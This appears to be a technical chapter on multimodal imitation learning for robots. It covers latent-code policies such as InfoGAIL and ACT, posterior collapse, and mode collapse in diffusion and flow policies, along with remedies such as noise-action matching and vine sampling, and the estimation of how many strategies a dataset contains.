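Merging similar cost functions after fitting removes duplicates that remain despite a prior. Nguyen and colleagues did this informally when they tried three rewards for the taxis, found that two were alike and returned to using two. Comparing the behaviour that the cost functions produce is safer than comparing their weights, since quite different weights can lead to the same driving. By that standard, the two enemy-killing clusters in *Mario Bros* should probably be merged, although they might produce different behaviour on a level where coins lie in the way of the enemies.

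## Imitation policies with a latent code for the strategy

A robot that only has to reproduce what people did doesn't need to know their costs. It needs a policy that can pass the table on either side without averaging the two, and an extra input can provide this. A latent-code policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ chooses its action from the observation $s$ and a code $z$, which comes from a distribution called the prior. With two codes, $z=1$ might produce walks on the left and $z=2$ walks on the right. Each code's policy can be a single Gaussian, or even output one fixed action, because the variety comes from the draw of $z$:

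$$\pi(a\mid s) = \sum_z p(z)\,\pi(a\mid s,z)$$

The policy draws the code once, at the door, and holds it for the whole walk. If it drew a new code at every step, it could keep switching sides on the way to the table. Five draws from two equally likely codes all agree only 1 time in 16. (Redrawing does less harm once the walker is clearly on one side, because the demonstrations from there all continue the same way.)

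The demonstrations aren't labeled with codes, so the model has to learn which code matches which strategy during training. Training also has to make the policy's actions depend on the code.

### Training against a discriminator

Two groups solved this in similar ways at about the same time: Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, and Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*. Both started from generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy against a discriminator, and added a second network that tries to recover the code from the behaviour. One round of InfoGAIL has four steps:

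1. Draw a batch of codes and run the policy in a simulator with each one, holding the code fixed during the run.
2. Train the discriminator $D(s,a)$ to output high values for the policy's state-action pairs and low values for the demonstrators'.
3. Train the second network, $Q(z\mid s,a)$, to predict which code produced each of the policy's pairs. The right answers are available because the algorithm drew the codes itself.
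4. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that it lowers

$$\mathbb{E}[\log D(s,a)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log Q(z\mid s,a)]$$

(Both methods also include a term for how random the policy's actions are.)

The first part of this objective rewards behaviour that resembles the demonstrations, but it doesn't require the policy to use the code. A policy that went left or right at random could score equally well with the discriminator. $Q$ would then predict the code no better than chance, and with two codes the average of $\log Q$ would be $\log\frac12$, or $-0.69$. If each code has its own side, $Q$ can give the correct code a probability near 1, and the average rises to about 0. Using the code therefore improves the objective by about $0.69\lambda$.

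Hausman and colleagues derive the same term from a different requirement. They want actions to vary widely when the code is unknown and very little when it is known, so they maximize the difference between two entropies. By Bayes' rule, $\pi(a\mid s,z) = p(z\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)/p(z)$, and taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$H(a\mid s) - H(a\mid s,z) = \mathbb{E}[\log p(z\mid s,a)] + H(z)$$

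The prior is fixed, so $H(z)$ is constant and only the code-recovery term affects the optimization. The exact $p(z\mid s,a)$ is unknown, so a network must approximate it.

A simulated arm learned from demonstrations of reaching two targets. Each code led the arm to a different target with the recovery term, but both codes led to the same target without it. With four targets and four codes, the arm reached all four with the term but only two without it. A simulated humanoid with 17 degrees of freedom learned to run forwards, run backwards and balance from a mixture of demonstrations of all three, although it ran backwards less well than its demonstrator. Without the recovery term, every code made it balance. The humanoid's demonstrators were trained policies, so their behaviours were probably cleaner and easier to separate than people's would be.

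Li and colleagues trained a policy on 80 human demonstrations in a racing simulator, in which the driver passed another car on the left or the right. The policy's inputs were camera images and some readings from the car. It learned to pass on the left with one code and on the right with the other. The network $Q$ assigned 81.9% of the demonstrated state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for $k$-means clustering and 90.8% for a neural network trained with the true labels.

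Without the latent code, the policy passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which scores one state-action pair at a time, so the policy could imitate many pairs from the left-hand passes without ever passing on the left.

Adversarial training requires new runs of the policy in every round, which is slow in a simulator and may be unsafe on a real robot. Bighashdel and colleagues showed that the recovery term also penalizes stretches of behaviour that several strategies share. Many later robot policies avoid both problems by training only on recorded demonstrations. Some infer the code with an encoder, some use discrete codes, and more recent ones often use diffusion or flow matching with no separate strategy code.

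### Inferring the code with an encoder

A conditional variational autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. During training, the encoder sees the demonstrated action as well as the observation, and outputs a distribution over codes, $q(z\mid a,s)$. The algorithm draws a code from it, and the decoder, which is the policy, tries to reconstruct the action from the code and the observation. The "action" is usually a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. When the robot runs, there is no demonstrated action to encode, so the code comes from the prior $p(z\mid s)$ instead. The training loss therefore includes a penalty for codes that differ from the prior:

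$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reconstruction error}] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s))\big]$$

Without the penalty, the encoder could copy most of the action into the code, and the decoder might fail on codes sampled from the prior. If $\beta$ is too large, the encoder outputs the prior for every demonstration, a failure called posterior collapse. The code is then noise, so the decoder learns to ignore it and the model becomes an ordinary regression policy.

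### How much information the code must hold

Datres and colleagues calculate when the penalty makes collapse unavoidable. Suppose $K$ strategies are equally likely at some observation. The observation doesn't reveal which one the demonstrator used, so the decoder can get this only from the code. No step from strategy to action, from action to code, or from code to reconstructed action can add information about the strategy. If the reconstruction always uses the right strategy, the code must therefore contain at least $\log K$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) of information about the action. This is 0.69 nats for two strategies, 1.39 for four and 2.77 for sixteen.

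The penalty limits how much the code can contain. Let $C$ be the loss of a policy that ignores the code, which pays no penalty whatever the value of $\beta$. The policy with the lowest total loss can't do worse than $C$, and its reconstruction error can't be negative, so $\beta$ times its penalty is at most $C$. The average penalty equals the information in the code plus the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's codes taken together. The mismatch can't be negative either, which gives

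$$\log K \;\le\; I(a;z\mid s) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\beta}$$

When $\beta$ exceeds $C/\log K$, the best policy under this loss cannot reliably reconstruct every strategy.

If the walkers are at offsets of about $-1$ and $+1$, each with a scatter of 0.1, and reconstruction is measured by absolute error, a policy that ignores the code has an error of 1. Recovering the side perfectly therefore can't minimize the total loss for any $\beta$ above $1/0.69$, or 1.44. A code that reveals the side reduces the error to 0.08 but adds a penalty of at least $0.69\beta$, which lowers the limit to 1.33. Above that value, ignoring the code gives a lower loss than recovering the side perfectly, so a better optimizer won't lead to perfect recovery.

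Datres and colleagues measured the collapse on two of their navigation tasks, Circle (two strategies) and Sequential (four strategies). They did one training run for each value of $\beta$.

| Task | $\beta$ | Information about the strategy (nats) | Reconstructions outside the demonstrated strategy | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0% | 77% |
| Circle | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 97% |
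| Circle | 0.1 | 0.57 | 5% | 90% |
| Circle | 0.31 | 0.11 | 31% | 17% |
| Circle | 0.62 and above | 0 | about 50% | 0% |
| Sequential | 0.001 | 1.39 | 0% | 92% |
| Sequential | 0.01 | 1.27 | 4% | 94% |
| Sequential | 0.02 | 0.86 | 22% | 73% |
| Sequential | 0.04 and above | 0 | about 75% | 0% |

For an error rate of 10%, the theory rules out values of $\beta$ above 1.25 on Circle and 0.365 on Sequential. Both policies collapsed at much lower values, and the Sequential policy collapsed even at a tenth of its limit. The limit is loose because it assumes that a good code could reduce the reconstruction error to zero. On Sequential, the code used 1.44 nats but reduced the error only from 0.347 to 0.307, which is about 0.028 per nat, compared with 0.25 per nat on Circle.

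Datres and colleagues base their suggested rule for choosing $\beta$ on this saving per nat. They train once with a small $\beta$, check that the code preserves the strategies, divide the reduction in error by the penalty, and set $\beta$ to half the result. The rule gives 0.125 for Circle and 0.014 for Sequential, and every value they tried below these kept the error under 10%. This is only a modest test, because those values include the runs used for the calculation. They also suggest watching the penalty during training. On Circle, keeping the error to 10% requires a penalty of at least 0.37 nats, so if the penalty settles below that, $\beta$ is too high.

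### The default of 10

Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a widely used policy for robot manipulation, has a latent code of this kind and sets $\beta$ to 10 by default. Datres and colleagues warn that this default is likely to produce unimodal policies. But they only tested values up to just under 5, and the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reconstruction error, so their tests alone don't show whether the default makes ACT's policies unimodal.

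*The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) supports the warning with measurements on ACT's own tasks, where it finds a reconstruction error of about 0.09 and little benefit from the code. If 0.09 is roughly the loss without a code, the code can carry at most $0.09/10$, or 0.009 nats per observation on average. That may be close to what it needs on average, since real choices between strategies may be rare. But fully encoding a choice between two strategies would add 6.9 to the loss at that observation, almost certainly far more than it could save.

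*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced ACT, reported that the code was crucial for learning from people. Without it, success on two simulated tasks with human demonstrations fell from 35.3% to 2%. Kang repeated the comparison and did not find this drop. Over ten pairs of training runs with the original images, success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder (95% confidence interval: −7.0 to 13.6). In another test, replacing the encoder's output with random noise throughout training gave 74% success on one task, about the same as training with or without the encoder. Kang could not determine what caused the published drop.

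A more basic limitation of ACT is that it always sets the code to zero, the mean of the prior, when the robot runs, so it produces one chunk for each observation however much information the code carried during training. *Smooth Action Chunking Via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* (2026) still describes ACT this way. If the codes for left and right were around $-1$ and $+1$, zero would fall between them, and the decoder might well average the routes. Kang built a task with a hidden choice and found that a small enough $\beta$ made the code useful for reconstruction but did not make the robot more successful. Lowering $\beta$ in ACT without also drawing the code at random therefore seems unlikely to recover the lost strategies.

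### When the prior misses the learned codes

In the results table above, the Circle policy with the smallest $\beta$ reconstructs every demonstration with the right strategy, yet fails on 23% of its runs, probably because the prior produces codes that were rare in the decoder's training. Suppose the encoder places left-hand walks near $z=-3$ and right-hand walks near $z=+3$, each with a spread of 0.1. A standard Gaussian prior produces a code within 0.2 of either value less than once in 200 draws. Training hasn't determined what the decoder should do with the other codes, so the decoder may send the robot into the table.

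Some methods drop the penalty on individual demonstrations and compare only the overall distribution of codes with the prior. Left-hand walks could then use the negative half of a Gaussian and right-hand walks the positive half. Together the halves match the prior exactly, so the code can identify the side without any penalty, and the $C/\beta$ limit no longer applies. In practice the match is imperfect. With one such method, 72% of codes from the encoder produced valid paths, but only 57% of codes from the prior did, averaged over the four navigation tasks. With the ordinary penalty, the averages were 65% for the encoder and 61% for the prior.

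For the same method, the gap grew to 21 percentage points on the two tasks with 16 strategies. It rose to 57 points when Datres and colleagues removed the terms that kept the codes well spread, the noise they added to the decoder's codes, and dropout. Learning the prior helped, and a flow model trained to produce the encoder's codes gave the highest share of valid paths from the prior, at 64%.

A fixed prior did even worse on Push-T, a benchmark in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and is scored from 0 to 1 on the overlap between block and target. A policy with a fixed Gaussian prior scored 0.0004. Learning a prior that depends on the image raised the score to 0.44, and matching codes to the prior separately for different images raised it to 0.75. All three policies reconstructed the demonstrations about equally well from the encoder's codes, so the reconstruction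 error would not have shown that the fixed prior performed so poorly.

### Discrete codes

A categorical code takes only discrete values, so a sample from the prior cannot fall between them. With $K$ equally likely categories, a code that identifies the strategy with certainty has a penalty of exactly $\log K$, the theoretical minimum.

Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, trained an imitation policy with a latent code for the strategy. Their encoder reads a whole recording and assigns it one category, which the policy keeps throughout the movement. They tested it on a simulated arm with four targets in 400 different layouts.

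| Policy | Success |
| --- | --- |
| No code | 33% |
| Gaussian code drawn from the prior | 50% |
| Gaussian code encoded from a successful demonstration | 77% |
| Categorical code | 98% |
| True labels given | 100% |

Hsiao and colleagues suggest that a random Gaussian code could send the arm to a point on the table with no target. Encoding a successful demonstration helped less than they expected, perhaps because the encoder hadn't been trained on the test layouts. The number of categories didn't have to be exactly right. With five or six categories, the policy still reached all four targets and used the extras to divide up movements towards the same target. In a driving task with three speeds, having only two categories forced the policy to merge some of the speeds.

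Behavior Transformer applies discrete codes to individual actions. It groups the demonstrated actions into clusters, then trains a transformer to predict the probability of each cluster and a small correction within it. Its successor, VQ-BeT, first learns a set of codes that can reconstruct chunks of actions, then trains a transformer to predict the codes from observations.

Datres and colleagues tested a simpler version that learned its codes and decoder in one stage and drew codes uniformly at run time. It had the best success rate of any method on the two tasks with 16 strategies, at 52%, but averaged only 67% on Sequential, where it sometimes collapsed completely. They suspect that two-stage training would be more stable, but did not test this. A second stage might also improve the choice of codes. Their version described each chunk with a pair of codes, which gave 16 possible pairs for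 the four strategies on Sequential, so a uniform draw could select a pair that training never used.

### Codes are not costs

A latent code can make a robot pass on the left, but it doesn't encode a reason for doing so. If that route is blocked, a planner with the walkers' cost function can compare the routes again, but the policy can only use what it learned from the old layout. An engineer also can't add a second cost function to the policy, such as the one for skidding.

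For any state-action pair, the ideal discriminator in adversarial training outputs the policy's share of the combined probability under the policy and the demonstrators. Once the policy matches the demonstrators exactly, this output is one half everywhere, so it does not favor any action over another. The discriminator therefore differs from a learned cost, even though the policy is trained to reduce its output. Li and colleagues present adversarial imitation as a way to learn a policy without directly estimating the reward.

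The codes also need not match what people intended. The recovery term rewards any difference that makes codes easy to tell apart, even one that the demonstrators never showed. Hausman and colleagues trained their arm with two codes on demonstrations that reached a single target in one consistent way. After they thinned out the demonstrations to make it easier for the codes to produce different behavior, the arm learned two different routes. A code can also miss real differences. When they used a continuous code for four targets, to avoid fixing the number of strategies in advance, it captured only two.

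The assumed prior can also distort the codes. InfoGAIL requires the probability of each code to be set in advance. Suppose 70% of people pass on the right, but the prior makes two codes equally likely. To match the demonstrations, one code could always produce passes on the right, but the other would then have to produce 40% on the right and 60% on the left. The second code would then contain both strategies, and a policy with a single Gaussian for each code may average them.

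Even a latent code that separates the strategies perfectly does not explain why the demonstrators use them. For the drivers who travel at about 20 or 30 metres per second, a two-valued code would give one policy for each speed, whether the drivers had two intentions or shared one cost function with two minima.

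## Diffusion and flow policies and the loss of demonstrated strategies

Diffusion and flow-matching policies start from random noise with the same dimensions as an action chunk and turn it into actions over several steps, so the noise determines which strategy the robot follows. In principle, these policies can reproduce any mixture of strategies. Yet each training step is a squared-error regression, the same kind of training that makes a regression policy average the demonstrated strategies.

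### From noise to actions

To train a flow policy, the algorithm takes a demonstrated chunk $a$ and its observation $s$, draws Gaussian noise $u$ of the same shape and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with the actions:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,u + t\,a$$

The network takes $x_t$, $t$ and $s$ as input and learns to predict $a-u$, the direction from the noise to the actions. When the robot runs, the policy samples new noise and follows the predicted directions from $t=0$ to $t=1$, often in about ten steps.

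Diffusion policies use a slightly different mixture, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,u$, where $\bar\alpha$ falls towards 0 as the noise increases. The network predicts either the clean actions or the noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step.

The best squared-error prediction is still an average, but only over the actions that could have produced the noisy input. Suppose that walkers pass the table at exactly $-1$ or $+1$, equally often. For an input $x$ at time $t$, the best guess at the demonstrated offset is

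$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{t\,x}{(1-t)^2}\right)$$

and the best direction is this guess minus $x$, divided by $1-t$. For an input of 0.3, the guess changes as follows:

| Time $t$ | Best guess at the offset |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 |

At $t=0$ the input is pure noise with no information about the walk, so the best guess is the middle of the table, and the policy first moves towards the average. As the noise falls, the same input becomes strong evidence for a walk on the right. If every prediction is exact, positive noise ends at $+1$ and negative noise at $-1$. With 70% of walkers on the right, the dividing line would move from $0$ to $-0.52$, and 70% of noise draws lie above that.

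### When the split comes too late

A network has to learn this split from data, and if the split comes late, a small error can eliminate a strategy. Suppose the network predicts 0.05 for every input until some time $t^*$ and predicts perfectly afterwards. Until $t^*$, a sample that started at $u$ is at $(1-t)u + 0.05t$. The noise term shrinks and the error term grows, so more and more samples drift to the right of centre.

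| Split begins at $t^*$ | Samples that end on the right |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 83% |
| 0.98 | 99% |

If the split never begins, every sample ends at 0.05, inside the table. The same weakness can therefore produce either mode collapse or averaging.

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found severe mode collapse in policies trained on balanced data. They used the Push-T task with the block turned 180° from its target, so pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well. The raw demonstrations split 43 to 57, but the researchers made the split exactly even by pairing each demonstration with its mirror image in every training batch. They trained ten policies from different random seeds and ran each one 50 times.

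On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its preferred direction, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way. The preferred direction varied between seeds, so the geometry of the task doesn't explain the preference.

To check whether the diffusion method itself was at fault, they replaced the network with an exact denoiser, which computes the best predictions directly from the demonstrated chunks for that starting observation. With the same sampler, it produced each direction about equally often. When each of its outputs from 256 noise draws was matched to the nearest demonstrated chunk, the matches included 174 different chunks. For the trained policies, the same draws matched only 2.6 different chunks on average. The exact denoiser just replays recordings, so it would make a poor policy in new situations, but it shows that the sampling procedure can keep both strategies.

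The researchers also measured how strongly the networks respond to the difference between the two directions. They moved the noisy input along the line between the centres of the two groups of actions, at the noise level where the directions begin to separate, and recorded how far the predicted action moved. It moved by 4.29 with the exact denoiser and by only 0.24 with the trained networks. This flat response is why a small error can determine the outcome in the walking example. Because the measurement was made after training, it can't show whether the flat response caused the collapse or occurred alongside it.

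### Matching noise to actions

Changing the training gives better evidence. Ordinary training draws the noise independently of the action, so similar noisy inputs can have opposite targets. Zhang and colleagues instead match a batch of noise samples one-to-one with the batch's action chunks, using the Hungarian algorithm to minimize the total distance between pairs.

Suppose a batch contains walks at $+1$ and $-1$, and the noise draws are 0.4 and $-0.7$. Pairing the right-hand walk with 0.4 gives a total distance of 0.9, while the opposite pairing gives 3.1, so the method uses the first. Over many batches, right-hand walks tend to get positive noise. The pure noise then contains evidence about the side, and the network doesn't have to begin from the average. The method needs no strategy labels and doesn't change the network or how the robot samples.

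With matching, the response on Push-T rose from 0.24 to 1.93, which is 45% of the exact value. The next table covers all seven tasks. The last two are on a real humanoid robot, which can use either arm.

| Task | Strategies | Rarest strategy, ordinary training | Rarest strategy, matching | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | 2 | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
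| Stack blocks | 2 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place bread | 2 | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Place shoe | 4 | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR code | 4 | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Fruit to plate | 2 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can to bin | 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

(The score is success, except on Push-T, where it measures how well the block covers the target.)

Matching helped on every task, which is good evidence that the pairing of noise and actions contributes to the collapse. But it didn't fully restore the balance in simulation. On Push-T, the policy still chose its preferred direction in 65% of runs. A policy that chose between the two directions at random would show about 56% over 50 runs, because the preferred direction is whichever one it chose more often.

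Scores fell on five of the seven tasks. The humanoid results come from one training run per method, and the gap between 75% and 60% is three successes in twenty, so the size of that loss is very uncertain. On the tasks with four strategies, Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the strategies that matching recovered, which the policies had not yet learned well. For the QR code, the recovered strategy worked in only two of five attempts. Excluding that strategy raises success to 31 of 40, or 78%, which is still below 87%, so the strategy accounts for only part of the drop.

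Matching noise to actions also ignores the observations, which may do further harm. A walker already left of the table has one sensible action, and training may pair that action mostly with negative noise. At run time, the robot can also draw positive noise in that position.

The point at which matching begins affects both balance and coverage. On Push-T, matching from the start instead of after 50 epochs gave nearly the same balance but reduced coverage to 90.3%. Starting after 100 epochs kept coverage at 95.8% but left 77% of runs in the preferred direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore start matching as soon as the policy reaches a task score of 60%, provided that every strategy still appears.

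### One recorded action for each observation

Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, attribute the loss of strategies to the data. In a continuous world, exactly the same situation almost never occurs twice, so a normal dataset holds one action for each observation. Such data are equally consistent with a demonstrator who chooses freely between strategies and one who always does the same thing in the same situation but changes abruptly between nearby ones. A large network can simply memorize the recorded action. Chengyang He (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argues that diffusion policies trained on little data work as lookup tables, and found that one still produced an action sequence from its training data when shown pictures of cats and dogs.

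Chew Chia and colleagues tested their explanation on an artificial task with four valid strategies for every observation. They kept the dataset at 1,000 observation-action pairs but varied the number of actions per observation. With one action for each of 1,000 observations, the policy produced a single strategy at each training observation, and drawing 100 samples hardly helped find the others. With 100 actions for each of ten observations, it produced all four about equally. The test made memorization very easy, since training used each pair more than a million times. When they increased the dataset to 100,000 pairs, one action per observation was enough for the policy to produce all four strategies.

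Sparse data can't explain the collapse on Push-T, though, because the demonstrations included at least 174 different chunks for the starting observation, in both directions. Policies can apparently lose strategies for either reason, and many robot datasets are probably sparse enough for memorization to matter.

The remedy, called vine sampling, is to stop at random moments and ask the demonstrator several times what to do from exactly the same state. In ten samples from one state of a simulated truck-unloading task, Chew Chia and colleagues found that the policy trained this way reached for three of the four available grasps, while the ordinary policy always chose the same one. Vine sampling helped most when the robot drew several plans, tried them in a simulator and kept the best, because this search only helps if the plans differ.

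Simpler ways of adding variety worked less well. Stopping training early helped the search, but not as much as vine sampling did. Adding noise to the encoded observation at run time brought the search's success rate close to that of vine sampling, but the robot unloaded more slowly, and when the search was turned off, the noise made it fail more often.

Collecting the vine data took about 30 times as much computation as collecting an ordinary dataset of the same size. It also requires a demonstrator who can answer repeatedly from the same state, such as a planning program or a person in a simulator that can be reset. The method would not work for forty people carrying full coffee cups, because they can't be returned to exactly the same stride.

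### How sharply the sampler must change

Even a well-trained policy has to turn some similar noise draws into very different actions. For the walkers, the noise varies continuously from values that lead left to values that lead right, so the output must cross the table, which spans $-0.6$ to $0.6$. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of noise, the noise values that lead into the table span an interval at least $1.2/L$ wide. If samples split evenly between left and right, at least 24% of them hit the table when $L$ is 2, 4.8% when it is 10 and 0.5% when it is 100.

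Datres and colleagues prove a general version for samplers whose only randomness is the initial noise. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between strategies, $N$ the number of strategies that each receive more than a share $\tau$ of the samples, and $B$ the share of samples that belong to no strategy. Then

$$L\,B \;\ge\; (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The proof starts from the fact that noise regions leading to different strategies must lie at least $\Delta/L$ apart. A classical inequality for Gaussian distributions then gives the least probability that the gaps can contain, however many dimensions the noise has. For 16 strategies with more than 1% each and no more than 1% invalid samples, $L/\Delta$ must be at least 20.

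They also derive a limit on the number of strategies alone, but it is very loose and less informative than the trade-off with invalid samples. At $\tau = 1\%$ and $L/\Delta = 1.67$, this limit allows about 900 strategies.

To measure it, they took pairs of noise draws that led to different strategies and generated paths from 101 blends of each pair. The sensitivity in the table is the sharpest change they found from one strategy to another, divided by the distance between the strategies. The results are for flow policies on the four navigation tasks described earlier.

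| Task | Strategies | Sensitivity | Invalid paths among the blends | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | negligible | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | negligible | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 55% | 41% |

The two tasks with 16 strategies combine low sensitivity with many invalid paths, as the theory predicts. But these two measurements aren't independent, because the sensitivity calculation divides by the width of the invalid stretch between two strategies, so a wider stretch lowers the sensitivity. The inequality also accounts for only a small part of the failures. At the measured sensitivities, the minimum share of invalid samples it implies is at most about 8% on Radial and 11% on Corridor, while the policies produced 53% and 59%. Policies with latent codes had similar success rates on these tasks, and the inequality applies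 to their decoders as well.

The practical warning is that training techniques that make a network smoother may also make it lose strategies or produce more invalid actions.

A flow policy can do very well when there are only two strategies. Datres and colleagues trained one on 90 demonstrations of a surgical robot grasping bowel tissue on either side of a sensitive area. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and used both sides equally, while a regression policy went to the sensitive area every time. Another of their flow policies, trained to push two blocks to two targets, used two different sequences almost equally after 200 epochs and reached an average of 1.61 of the 2 goals. After 1,000 epochs, it used only one sequence and reached an average of 0.47. Zhang and colleagues also found that their ordinary policies concentrated on fewer strategies as training went on, so counting strategies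 at several points during training is worthwhile.

### Changing strategy between chunks

A policy that retains both strategies can still fail by alternating between them, as a latent-code policy can if it keeps redrawing its code. Robots usually carry out only part of an action chunk before planning again. *SEAM* (2026) uses the term "multimodal bifurcation" for cases where independent noise leads consecutive chunks to follow incompatible strategies. If a policy goes left or right with equal probability, two independent chunks go different ways half the time, and with a 70:30 split they do so 42% of the time. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports a driving policy that could turn either left or right but behaved inconsistently on complex city streets. It adds a regression output, used only in training, that is meant to improve what the network learns from the images.

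*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) reports that replanning less often reduces the switching but makes the robot slower to react. Blending overlapping chunks smooths the motion but produces poor actions, as one would expect if one chunk goes left and the other right.

Most remedies tie each chunk to the one before. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes two earlier methods, bidirectional decoding and real-time chunking. The first samples several chunks and rejects those that don't continue the previous plan, while the second makes the new chunk follow from actions the robot is already certain to carry out. *IntentVLA* (2026) gives the policy recent camera images, which may show what the robot was doing. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) keeps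 the starting noise of successive plans related.

*WarmPrior* (Kang, Kim et al., 2026) starts each new chunk of actions near an earlier one instead of from pure noise. In one version, the policy predicts twice as many actions as it needs, and the second half, plus some fresh noise, becomes the next starting point. The robot keeps to its plan when little noise is added, but can choose again when there is more. On a simulated assembly task with demonstrations from several people, the success rate rose from 65.9% to 72.7%. Part of the gain probably comes from easier predictions, because the starting point is already close to the answer.

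These remedies can't restore a strategy that the policy never produces. A collapsed policy doesn't switch sides, but fixing the collapse may cause it to start, and it would then need one of these remedies.

A robot sometimes ought to switch from one demonstrated behavior to another. In *Implicit Behavior Coordination from Sub-Task Demonstrations by Exploiting Overlap-Induced Multimodality*, Shokry, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026) train one flow policy on separate, unlabeled recordings of navigating, opening drawers, picking and placing. Where the recordings overlap, the policy can sample several continuations, and a second network picks the one it rates best for the whole task. On their longest task, this selection raised success from 64.0% to 68.5%, a small gain given that the flow policy's own results varied by 8.6 points. A simpler version of the second network, which learned an action's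 value only from the recording that contained it, lowered success to 55.5%.

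## Measuring how many strategies a dataset holds and whether they matter

Policies that can represent several strategies often need more computation to run. In simulation tests by Datres and colleagues, a flow policy produced about 6 action chunks per second, while a regression policy produced about 34. Before choosing a policy that can represent several strategies, it helps to know how many the demonstrations contain and what the robot would lose by reproducing only one.

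### Counting strategies at one state

If forty people started from the same state, we could count the clusters in what they did next. Recordings almost never contain the same state twice, so an estimator has to pool actions from nearby states, which can create false clusters. Suppose everyone tries to walk down the middle of a corridor. People who have drifted left steer right, and people who have drifted right steer left. Pooling their next actions gives two clusters, although each position has only one sensible action.

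Datres and colleagues designed an estimator that allows for this. For a chosen state, it has five steps:

1. Find nearby states in other demonstrations of the same task, taking at most one from each demonstration.
2. Take the sequence of actions that followed each of these states, and compress it to the two numbers that capture most of the variation.
3. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the states and actions together, using the Bayesian information criterion to choose the number of Gaussians.
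4. Fix the state at the chosen one, which turns the mixture into a distribution over actions at that state alone. In the corridor, this distribution should have one peak.
5. Draw 4,096 samples from it, move each one uphill to a peak, and record the share $m_\ell$ that reaches each peak $\ell$.

The estimator counts peaks instead of Gaussians because a single lopsided cluster may need several Gaussians to describe it. It ignores peaks with less than 2.5% of the samples, rescales the other shares to add up to one, and calculates their entropy in bits:

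$$H = -\sum_\ell m_\ell \log_2 m_\ell$$

The Shannon entropy $H$ of the strategy distribution is 0 bits when a dataset holds one strategy and 1 bit when it holds two equally common ones. The effective number of strategies is $2^H$, which equals the plain count when all strategies are equally common and is lower when some are rarer than others.

The plain count is sensitive to the cutoff. Suppose that of forty walkers, twenty pass the table on the left, nineteen on the right, and one climbs over it. The climber is exactly 2.5% of the group, so a cutoff of 2.5% gives three strategies and 3% gives two. The effective number changes much less, from 2.2 to 2.0. Datres and colleagues used 2.5% throughout, so their results don't show how much the cutoff matters on real data.

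The count also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For Kitchen, a benchmark in which a simulated arm does several kitchen tasks in any order, the 30-action estimates averaged 1.00 clusters with the smallest neighbourhood, 1.23 with the middle one and 1.15 with the largest. The smallest probably contained too few demonstrations to justify a second cluster, so a count of one can be a sign of sparse data.

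An earlier version of the same paper instead measured the variance of the actions that followed the 25 nearest states, divided by the variance of actions in the whole dataset. This ratio is easier to compute, but it can't distinguish two careful groups from one erratic group, for the same reason a single Gaussian can't.

### Estimates for robot datasets

The table gives counts averaged over states sampled from each dataset, using the middle neighbourhood size. UR3 BlockPush is the task with two blocks and two targets, and LIBERO and Meta-World are collections of simulated manipulation tasks. The tissue data are the recordings of a real surgical robot grasping on either side of a sensitive area.

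| Dataset | Strategies over the next 10 actions | Strategies over the next 30 actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| UR3 BlockPush, LIBERO, Meta-World | 1.01 to 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.07 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

In the tissue data, the estimated number of strategies depends on the horizon. The two approaches probably look alike for the first few movements, so ten actions often aren't enough to separate them. With 30 actions, the average count is higher than the two strategies the demonstrators intended, so the estimator found at least three in some states. But the average entropy at that horizon is only 0.76 bits, an effective number of about 1.7 strategies. An even split between two would give 1 bit, so at least some of the clusters must be small.

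The average count can be close to 1 even when the demonstrators had choices. If a walk lasts 60 steps and both sides of the table are open only for the first three, the average is $(3\times2 + 57\times1)/60$, or 1.05, even though every walker chose a side. Datres and colleagues make a similar point about branching states. Push-T appears to be such a case, because most states in its dataset come after the choice between clockwise and anticlockwise.

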